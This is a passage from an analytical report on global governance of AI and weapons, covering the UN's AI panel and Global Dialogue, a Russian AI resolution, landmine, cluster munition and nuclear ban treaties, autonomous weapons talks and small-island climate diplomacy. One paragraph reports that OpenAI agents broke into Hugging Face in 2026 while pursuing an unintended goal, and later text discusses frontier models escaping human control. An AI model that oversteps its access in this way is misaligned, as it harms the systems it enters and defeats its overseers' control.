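The negotiators are due to finish the convention and two additional agreements in 2027. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reported that the Second Committee approved another text on tax cooperation on 24 November 2026, but there is no treaty yet. A treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and many of the largest multinational companies have their headquarters in the US, which limits what the coalition can win by votes alone. Taxing a multinational usually requires information and cooperation from its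 home country, whereas a government can obtain a cheaper drug if it has a compulsory licence and a willing manufacturer.

### Creating the UN's AI panel and Global Dialogue

The UN's new AI bodies are also an attempt to move discussion out of small clubs such as the G7 and the OECD. In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the resolution that established them, and the General Assembly adopted it by consensus in August 2025. Speaking for the Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, Iraq's delegate said that the bloc's flexibility in the talks did not mean it had given up its core demands for training, resources and a real say (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council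 Equitable Representation*).

Tony Oweke represented the bloc of 134 countries in UN negotiations on AI. He writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating its experts, while rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel would set its own procedures.

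The rich countries' position helps the panel's credibility in some ways. The UN's climate panel lets governments review drafts and approve its summaries, which gives them a stake in the findings but contributes to a reporting cycle of six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year, which suits a fast-changing technology. But governments may find a report easier to ignore if they had little part in producing it.

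Both sides wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel, but Oweke notes that four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. The US and Paraguay voted against, according to the United Nations. Lederer's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported that Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member. The panel includes two experts from the US, despite its opposition, and two from China.

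Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make binding rules. The panel reviews existing research and publishes annual reports and shorter briefs. Its members serve until February 2029. The Dialogue is a meeting of all UN member states, and companies, academics and campaign groups also take part. Its mandate covers only one more session after the first.

### What the Geneva meeting produced

The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets their appointment as an effort to shift attention away from the Western countries that usually dominate such meetings. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations, which included more than 60 ministers. The US sent an adviser from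 the White House science office.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the consultations before the meeting, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose first priority was capacity-building, meaning help with skills, infrastructure and institutions. Most other groups put safety first.

Governments also disagreed among themselves. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no reference to human rights in the Group of 77's statement, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law. The article argues that access to AI is the subject on which the Dialogue could produce commitments, because it came up repeatedly and fits the UN's work on development.

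The co-chairs published their summary in September. They saw agreement emerging on four points: AI's promise for development, the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and children, and the need for international cooperation. These points are broad enough that almost any government could accept them. The co-chairs also acknowledged continuing differences over what AI governance should cover, what its priorities should be and which institutions should be responsible for it.

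Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) finds more promise in a proposal from Geneva for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Costa Rica suggested a minimum level of compatibility between national systems by 2027. Countries would use the same terms, classify risks in comparable ways and report incidents in formats that others could use. This could save smaller countries some work and let their companies show compliance in several markets without repeating every test. Chatham House admits that the Dialogue could not impose binding limits on the US or China.

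The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. They have a harder job than their predecessors. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

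### What the scientific panel has contributed

The panel first met in March 2026 and presented its preliminary report in Geneva. In the report, it documented how much of the world's computing power is in the US and China. It also argued that giving everyone access to AI would not be enough to close the gap, because countries differ in their capacity to influence how the technology develops. This supported what developing countries had been arguing. The co-chairs, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

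The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on 21 September, the day Norway and Finland launched their Call. The brief covered the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face that summer. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together in a real system: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents, and suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security as well as company policy.

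The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. At an event in New York the same day, several members warned against apocalyptic language, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. The panel released the brief unedited, with less scientific review than an annual report would get. Still, it gave governments without frontier labs an assessment of an American company's failure from a body the General Assembly had created, so they did not have to rely on the company's own account. There is no public evidence so far that any government or company changed its rules because of it.

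These reports could do for AI what the World Health Organization's work did for medicines. But developing countries could take that work back to the WTO, which had binding rules, a council that had to hear them and a decision the US wanted. AI has no such body, and countries with no say in the decisions of AI companies and foreign governments can't reopen them with a good report. They could use the panel's findings where they have some say, such as in standards bodies and their own parliaments, though the panel's influence would then be more scattered than the Doha Declaration's.

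### The vote on Russia's AI resolution

On 25 November 2026, the United Nations reported that the Second Committee had approved a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57. The draft mainly concerned support for the panel and the Dialogue after their first year. It also called for a central UN role in discussions of non-military AI, technology transfer, more technical capacity in poorer countries, linguistic diversity and "digital sovereignty", meaning a country's control over its own digital systems. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) adds that the draft called for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life, and lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors.

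Reports differ on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN press release, gives 47. Russian outlets give 42, mostly citing Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov. EconoTimes also gives 47 for a trade resolution from the same meeting, so it may have confused the two counts. The difference doesn't affect the outcome, because abstentions don't count as votes cast.

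| UN vote | For | Against | Abstentions | Share of votes cast in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cooperation, Second Committee, November 2023 | 125 | 48 | 9 | 72% |
| Members of the AI panel, General Assembly, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | 98% |
| Russian AI draft, Second Committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 42 or 47 | 58% |

The Russian draft won 79 of the 136 votes cast, enough for the simple majority the committee requires but short of the 91 needed for two thirds. The General Assembly requires two thirds only for what the UN Charter calls "important questions", such as recommendations on peace and security, so the draft would normally need only a simple majority there too. But the 79 states in favour make up only 41% of the UN's membership, which makes it hard to present the result as world opinion.

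The states that voted against the draft gave several reasons. The US argued that it favoured particular technologies, and the UK said the vote showed there was no consensus. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital process before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural.

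Chumakov gave a different explanation, according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). He said some states had opposed prioritising developing countries' needs and raising concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology. He also said Russia had removed the most contentious passages during the talks, after others accused it of setting up parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue and giving too much attention to open-source technology. Both explanations may be partly true, since a government that dislikes a text has good reason to complain about procedure.

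### Whose majority it was

This majority arguably spoke for countries on the margin. Brazil, Egypt and India voted for the draft, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). The draft's requests for technology and training resemble what the Group of 77 has sought for years, and Cuba argued in the debate that developing countries needed a meaningful role in setting the rules. Russia is a major military power with a Security Council veto, but it is far behind the US and China in AI.

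The vote weakens this case. The Group of 77 has 134 members, so at least 55 of them did not vote for a text that was supposed to serve their interests. The tax resolution got 46 more votes after a campaign led by African governments themselves. Mexico supported the Russian draft but asked others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and Dialogue. Zambia abstained because no one had secured the money poorer countries would need to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue.

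The draft also suited Russia. It left out military uses of AI, and in 2025 Russia had joined the US in voting against a General Assembly resolution on that subject, which passed by 167 votes to five. Russia also benefited from a vote that put Western governments in opposition to development, whatever happened afterwards. China, which also voted for the draft, has long argued that the main forum for AI should be the UN, where it can often count on more support than the US can.

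A resolution sponsored by a major power can still be useful to weaker states. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American draft on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, after more than 120 countries had backed it (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). A Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity passed that July with American support. Both gave smaller states language they could use later without having to choose between the two powers. Voting on the Russian draft meant taking a side, which many preferred not to do.

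The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December 2026, and no vote had been reported by 5 December. It will be worth comparing the number of states that vote against it with the 57 that did so in committee. On tax, opposition fell from 48 states to nine in just over a year, after most opponents decided the talks would go ahead without them.

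## Making treaties without the major powers

Some coalitions have gone beyond winning UN votes and written treaties without the US, Russia or China. They accept that these treaties won't bind the states that matter most, but hope the treaties will still change how those states behave.

The bans on antipersonnel landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017) came about this way. Some governments and campaigners want a fourth ban, on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

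### How a coalition gets to a treaty

The process usually has four steps:

1. A body that works by consensus, where one objecting state can block a result, fails to agree on strong rules.
2. A small core group of governments starts its own talks, mainly for states that already accept the goal.
3. Campaigners supply evidence of harm and put pressure on governments at home.
4. The willing states adopt a treaty, by a vote if necessary, and try to recruit the others afterwards.

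The landmine ban set the pattern. In May 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus, restricted mines further but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them with an invitation to return to sign a treaty by the end of 1997. Austria wrote the first draft. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines lobbied governments, and the Red Cross contributed evidence from surgeons who had treated mine victims.

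The US joined the final talks on the landmine ban in Oslo and asked for several changes, including an exception for the Korean peninsula. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so the US could have blocked an agreement there until it got those changes. In Oslo, a two-thirds majority could settle disputes, so the other governments could refuse the changes and still adopt a treaty. They refused, and the US left. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

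### How a treaty might affect states outside it

The stigma effect is pressure on states outside a treaty that arises because the treaty marks a practice as unacceptable. Supporters of these bans expect it to work in several ways:

- Trade: manufacturers lose customers as more states join.
- Alliances: members' armed forces can't help an ally use the weapon, which complicates joint operations.
- Finance: banks and pension funds stop investing in companies that make it.
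- Reputation: a government that uses the weapon has to defend this at home and abroad, and officials who dislike the weapon have a new argument against it.

The effect is hard to prove, because a government may give up a weapon it no longer needs. The US stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before there was a treaty to stigmatise them. Better evidence comes from cases where a state or company outside the treaty gave up something it wanted, or continued to hold back after the weapon became useful again.

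| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 1997 | 2008 | 2017 |
| Leading states | Canada, Austria, Norway, South Africa and others | Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa |
| Members | 162 | More than 100 | 75 |
| Main states outside | US, Russia, China, India, Israel | US, Russia, China, India, Israel | All nine nuclear-armed states and NATO's members |
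| Withdrawals | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Lithuania | None |

### Landmines

The landmine treaty has the best record of the three. More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the campaign's latest annual monitoring report, 15 states outside the treaty still make them or keep the option to, and only five appear to be producing or developing them. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 157 of the 162 report having none in stock. Open international trade in these mines had almost stopped by the end of the 1990s.

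The US never joined the treaty, but for a long time its conduct was consistent with the stigma effect. It stopped making antipersonnel mines in 1997, hardly used any after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 gave up using them outside the Korean peninsula. This restraint required little sacrifice, since the US was not defending its own borders against an invasion. According to Common Dreams' *'Truly Barbaric'*, the Biden administration first aimed to join the treaty but then, in 2024, approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.

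The Trump administration lifted earlier limits on mine use in 2025. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* also cites visual evidence that US forces may have dropped antivehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. The treaty covers only antipersonnel mines, so it would not apply to these.

Russia's war in Ukraine also led five member states to leave the treaty, the first withdrawals in its history. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) records that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later. All five countries are on or near Russia's border, and they cited the "security situation in our region", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

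Poland wants almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and its officials have raised the possibility of exporting some to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's order would equal more than a quarter of all the mines that the treaty's members have destroyed. Finland plans to start making one million mines in 2028.

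Ukraine is still a member but announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty while it fights Russia. The treaty does not allow this, as several other members have pointed out. Ukraine has since made and used new mines, including some that drones can drop. Russia, which never joined, has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022.

Governments that left or broke the treaty faced a lot of criticism. At least 22 member states, the Red Cross, the UN Secretary-General and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern about the withdrawals, and about 80,000 Europeans signed a petition against them. None of the five governments that withdrew changed its mind. Reputational pressure didn't keep European democracies in the treaty even though they had already given up their mines, so it is unlikely to have much effect on a major power that thinks it needs a weapon.

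But no country outside that region has left, and Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. More than a quarter were in Myanmar, which was never a member. The treaty seems to hold fairly well for states that don't expect an invasion.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters many smaller bomblets. Some don't explode on landing and can kill people years later. Israel dropped huge numbers of them on southern Lebanon in 2006, and that November the CCW's members failed to agree on negotiations to restrict cluster munitions. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced separate talks. Twenty years later, as prime minister, he launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

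Talks on a treaty banning cluster munitions began in Oslo in February 2007, and 107 states adopted it in Dublin in May 2008. The UK had wanted to keep some of its cluster munitions but agreed to give them up during the final meeting. Members have since destroyed all their declared stocks, which contained nearly 180 million bomblets.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions provides some of the clearest evidence that stigma can affect companies in a country that didn't sign a treaty. About a dozen member states, including Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand, passed laws against investing in companies that make these weapons. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced that it would stop making them, citing weak orders and a political climate that made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. Saudi Arabia's use of American cluster munitions in Yemen had contributed to that climate,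 so the treaty was probably not the only cause of Textron's decision.

Stopping production didn't prevent use, because the US still had large stocks. Russia and Ukraine both used cluster munitions after Russia's 2022 invasion, and the US began supplying Ukraine from its old stocks in 2023. The UK, Canada and other allies restated their opposition to these weapons, but the deliveries continued. Lithuania, which had no such weapons, left the treaty in March 2025 so it could acquire them.

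### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear ban took a different route, through the UN General Assembly. After the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to reach consensus at their five-yearly review conference in 2015, Austria, Mexico, South Africa and others took the subject to the Assembly, where the nuclear powers had no veto. States adopted the ban in July 2017 by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands voted against, Singapore abstained, and the nuclear-armed states and almost all their allies did not take part.

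Many members of the landmine treaty gave up stockpiled mines. The nuclear ban's members had no nuclear weapons to give up, so nearly all its effect on disarmament has to come from stigma. There is some sign of that stigma in finance. In January 2018, the large Dutch pension fund ABP said it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons, citing social and international changes. But other investors have kept financing these companies, whose main customers are governments with no intention of disarming.

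The nuclear weapons ban treaty has had no visible effect on arsenals. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president of the General Assembly expects the number to grow, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). States stopped using nuclear weapons in war after 1945, decades before the treaty, so their non-use can't be attributed to it.

The treaty's first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026). The members agreed on a UN-run programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with governments and organisations willing to help them, but postponed a proposed trust fund. They adopted their declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete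 News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Consensus is easier to reach when the nuclear-armed states are absent.

The members also called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, because of the risks of using AI in command and early-warning systems. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had already influenced the nuclear powers. In the previous two weeks, Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had expanded compensation for victims of its own tests. Veterans and victims in both countries had been campaigning for decades, so the timing suggests that the conference had an influence but doesn't prove it. Neither measure limits the weapons themselves.

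Critics have long argued that the ban would damage the Non-Proliferation Treaty by drawing attention away from it. The treaty's review conference did end without consensus in May 2026, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. But the 2015 conference also ended without consensus, before the ban existed, so rivalry between the nuclear powers is a more likely explanation.

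### The votes on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW since 2014. The convention's members last restricted the use of a weapon in 1996, though they agreed in 2003 on rules for clearing unexploded munitions. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays reporting by *The Guardian*, slightly overstates the problem when it says the convention has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years.

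Frustrated governments, led by Austria, have used the General Assembly to put pressure on the CCW. The Assembly's disarmament committee has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023:

| Year | Votes in favour | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | A report by the UN Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | Talks in New York that all states could join |
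| 2025 | 156 | Completion of the CCW's draft elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163 | Negotiation of an instrument |

Support stayed about the same while the requests became more demanding. Few states voted against. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as the opponents in 2023. The US voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 but against in 2025.

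When the full Assembly voted in December 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia were against. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists 15 states that abstained, including China, India, Israel, Türkiye, Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. Within nine months of the vote, the last four had all given notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. States that fear an invasion are apparently reluctant to rule out any kind of weapon, even when they are small and otherwise support international law.

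### What happened in Geneva in November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The CCW's review conference that November was the last realistic chance to start negotiating one in time. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating binding rules, and RBC-Ukraine reported that they wanted to finish within a year. A proposal with a 2028 deadline had broader support.

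Several of the seven had acted without the major powers before. Austria, Ireland and Mexico had helped lead the campaigns to ban cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and Belgium was the first country to outlaw landmines and cluster munitions at home.

Russia held up the start of the conference by demanding limits on the participation of EU representatives and campaign groups, according to The Insider, a Russian news outlet. It had used a similar tactic before, when its objections to observers forced the convention's 2024 annual meeting to proceed informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*).

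The main dispute was over what states would commit to doing. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the drafts as they changed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty, so the choice of details is not neutral, but the sequence shows how a consensus rule can weaken a text:

- On Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
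- On Friday afternoon, the proposal was for a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what that meant.
- At about two on Saturday morning, states were considering whether to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument" that would include prohibitions and restrictions but might not be binding.
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

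Earlier that week, Guterres had asked the delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). A majority had wanted the same, but kept making concessions in the hope that Russia and the US would agree.

Under the resulting mandate, a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in war) applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, which states will also have to decide by consensus.

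### Why military powers objected

Russia argues that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and makes new rules unnecessary. The argument has some merit, because commanders already have to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. The Red Cross replies that users of an autonomous weapon may not be able to predict or limit its effects well enough to obey those rules. It therefore wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest.

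Reports differ on how much the US was to blame. Løvold blames both the US and Russia. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that the American delegation had looked for a compromise, while the Russians had not negotiated in good faith. But the US didn't want a binding treaty either, and RBC-Ukraine reported that the Americans had suggested taking five years to agree on a mandate. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, also names Israel as an opponent.

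The position of several middle powers is less clear. According to *The Guardian*, European and NATO states, Ukraine, China and Iran all supported a new protocol or were open to one. But it also reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement. Both can be true only if some governments were willing to accept a protocol they didn't want. All six countries develop AI-based weapons, so some of the states with enough diplomatic influence to lead a separate process have reasons not to.

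### Was the outcome a success?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. The conference's Swiss president shared this view, pointing out that the CCW had never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons.

The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, just as it had spoken of "missed opportunities" after the previous review conference, in 2021. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported harsher criticism from campaigners. Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition against these weapons, complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International said states were putting off the problem for two more years.

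The campaigners' assessment seems more accurate than Nakamitsu's, though she is right that the new mandate goes further than another round of discussion. The same states will still have a veto in 2028, and nothing in the mandate makes Russia more likely to accept binding rules then. By that time, armies will have bought and used many more autonomous weapons.

### Staying in Geneva or leaving

If the talks stall again in 2028, supporters of a treaty will have to decide whether to keep negotiating under the consensus rule. They could instead hold their own conference, as Canada and Norway did, or negotiate in the General Assembly, as states did on nuclear weapons.

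The main argument for staying with the CCW is that it includes the US, Russia, China and most other states that develop these weapons. A protocol they accepted, even a modest one, might change more on the battlefield than a strong treaty among states that don't have the weapons. In August 2026, Guterres and the president of the Red Cross called the Geneva conference "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The conference then failed to start negotiations, so they may now see it differently.

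Leaving the CCW would be quicker. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said during the Geneva conference that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, which is how long the cluster munition ban took from its first meeting to its adoption. The landmine ban was ready to sign 14 months after Axworthy's invitation. The CCW has discussed autonomous weapons for more than 12 years. The General Assembly would also include the many states that haven't joined the CCW. In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, Stop Killer Robots argued that some states favour long mandates in Geneva because those mandates keep the subject out of the Assembly.

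Campaigners have argued for years for taking the talks outside the CCW. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* argued before the 2021 conference that states should either negotiate in the CCW or start negotiations on their own. After that conference failed, UNA-UK, a British group that supports the UN, called for a return to the conditions that had produced the landmine and cluster munition treaties, but governments kept the talks in Geneva.

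One reason may be that no state has taken the role Canada and Norway played. Neither was among the seven states that made the 2026 proposal, although both showed through the frontier AI declarations that they are willing to lead on AI. Voting for a resolution is also easier than joining a treaty. Of the 163 states that voted for negotiations in October 2026, only around 100 spoke up for binding rules in Geneva a month later. Part of the gap is because the CCW has only 128 members.

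The two options also overlap. The experts' draft could become the starting point for separate talks if a few governments prepare for them before 2028. The threat of such talks might make the US or Russia more flexible in Geneva, but only if they believe the coalition would leave.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce than the landmine ban, where investigators can find the mines in the ground. The same drone may be able to attack with or without a person's approval, depending on its software, so investigators can't tell from a destroyed vehicle whether a human chose the target. A ban on weapons designed only to hunt people would be easier to check than a general requirement for human control.

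### Could this work for frontier AI?

A coalition could try to limit the training of frontier models in the same way, but it would have much less to give up. Most of the leading models and the chips are in the US and China, so a treaty without those two countries would resemble the nuclear ban, with members mostly promising not to do something they weren't doing.

Partial membership would also achieve less for frontier AI than for landmines. When one country stops laying mines, its own farmers and neighbours are safer, whatever other countries do. But if the danger is that a frontier model escapes human control and causes harm worldwide, a single developer outside the treaty could be enough to cause the disaster. Halving the number of companies that train such models might reduce the risk by much less than half, and could even increase it if the more careful companies were the ones that stopped.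 The problem is less serious for local harms, such as police misuse of AI, because one country's restraint protects its own people.

Compliance is harder to observe as well. The landmine treaty relies mainly on governments' own reports and on the campaign's researchers, who can use hospital records, photographs and mines found in the ground. A large data centre and its power supply are visible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. A limit on computing power would have to tighten over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Inspectors would need access to data centres and company records, and states outside the treaty would have no duty to let them in.

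The remaining source of pressure is stigma. Textron could stop making cluster munitions because they were a small part of its business, but OpenAI or Anthropic would have to give up the work that attracts most of their investors. Withdrawals from the landmine treaty also suggest that stigma weakens when a government sees a weapon as essential to its security, and the US and Chinese governments already see AI that way.

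AI companies may be more exposed to stigma in other respects. They sell to the public as well as to governments, and they depend on researchers who could work elsewhere. If a treaty persuaded many of these researchers that training beyond some limit was indefensible, companies might find it harder to recruit. No one has tested this, and high pay and the fear of losing to a rival would give researchers reasons to join anyway.

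Supporters of a proposed middle-power agreement against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) want to add economic pressure to the stigma. A coalition could also start with practices that are easier to define and that many governments already oppose, such as letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Or it could write a treaty on frontier AI now and keep it ready in case an accident changes minds in Washington and Beijing. Ireland's proposal on nuclear weapons already existed when Kennedy took office, but it also let the nuclear powers keep their weapons.

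## How people who bear the harm gain influence

The treaty campaigns relied on sympathetic governments. Many people harmed by a technology have no government willing to speak for them, and some have a government that sides with the company responsible. They have three main ways to turn harm into rules:

- Testimony and evidence: they describe what happened to them, and researchers measure it, until officials find it hard to deny.
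- Courts: they sue, or persuade a government to ask a court for an opinion. A judge can make a company answer questions that it ignored when campaigners asked them.
- Refusal: they withhold labour, data or land that a project needs.

Testimony works only if someone with power cares about it, and a lawsuit needs a court with authority over the defendant. Refusing to provide what a company wants fails if the company can easily get it elsewhere.

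### The boomerang pattern

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) gave the best-known explanation of how local groups get round an unhelpful government. When a government blocks them, they take their case to organisations abroad, which persuade foreign governments or international bodies to pressure it. Keck and Sikkink call this the boomerang, and E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* describes it as a local–international–local pattern.

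The boomerang works best against a government that depends on other countries for aid, trade or approval. The US and China are much less dependent, so foreign pressure on them is weaker. Their companies may be easier to pressure, because they have customers, contractors and offices in countries whose courts can hear complaints against them.

*Inverting the Boomerang* (2016) describes campaigns that international organisations start themselves before recruiting local groups. These campaigns may have less claim to represent the people harmed, because outsiders chose the goal. The same concern could apply to AI campaigns, since lawyers and researchers in rich countries often help to run them.

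### Small islands and the 1.5°C limit

People on small islands threatened by rising seas have an advantage most harmed communities lack, because their governments share the danger and can vote at the UN. These governments formed the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) in 1990, before talks on the UN climate convention began. According to *The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations* (Ourbak and Magnan, 2017), the alliance represents a fifth of the UN's members but only about 5% of the world's population.

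AOSIS has campaigned since 2008 to keep global warming below 1.5°C. Grenada's prime minister argued for this limit on its behalf at the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit (Common Dreams, 2015). A few weeks earlier, the Maldives' cabinet had met underwater to publicise the threat. The summit settled on 2°C, but Scientific American's *Has the Original U.N. Climate Goal Been Forgotten?* notes that governments also agreed to compare the effects of the two limits by 2015.

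This gave the islands another chance to influence the negotiations. The comparison appeared a few months before the 2015 Paris summit and concluded that 2°C was not a safe limit. Meanwhile, AOSIS had gained the support of many African and Asian countries. The Marshall Islands also brought rich and poor countries together in small private meetings, which grew into the High Ambition Coalition.

Halfway through the Paris climate summit, 114 governments supported limiting warming to 1.5°C, according to Climate Analytics' *Turning up the heat* (2015). Saudi Arabia objected, and negotiators from several large countries were surprised that the limit had come up at all. The French hosts realised they would not get an agreement without it. The final text commits governments to hold warming well below 2°C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

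Both accounts of Paris come from people close to the islands. Ourbak handled relations with low-lying countries for the French hosts, and the Climate Analytics writer advised St Lucia. But the sequence they describe fits the claim that the islands had influence, because the islands made the demand years before the big emitters accepted it.

The islands got less of what they wanted on money. They did not get the special access they sought to grants for adapting to climate change. They won a separate article on "loss and damage", meaning harm that countries can't avoid by adapting, but under the accompanying decision, the article provided no basis for liability or compensation.

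The 1.5°C limit has not changed emissions enough either. The first national pledges pointed to about 3°C of warming. *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) traces how a political demand became the reference point for climate science and policy even as it looked increasingly unreachable. AOSIS's lead negotiator noted in an article from PINA, a Pacific news agency, that global warming reached 1.5°C in 2024. The limit applies to the long-term average, so one hot year does not breach it, but little room for further warming remains.

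### From a classroom in Vanuatu to the International Court of Justice

In 2019, 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific's campus in Vanuatu started a campaign to get the International Court of Justice to say what international law requires of states on climate change. Only certain UN bodies can ask the Court for an advisory opinion, so the students wrote to the leaders of Pacific countries, and Vanuatu's government took up the idea in 2021.

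Palau had proposed something similar ten years earlier without success. Vanuatu spent longer building support and did not accuse any particular country in its question. The students' organisation, Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change, recruited youth groups elsewhere to lobby their own governments. More than 130 countries co-sponsored Vanuatu's request, and the UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote in March 2023.

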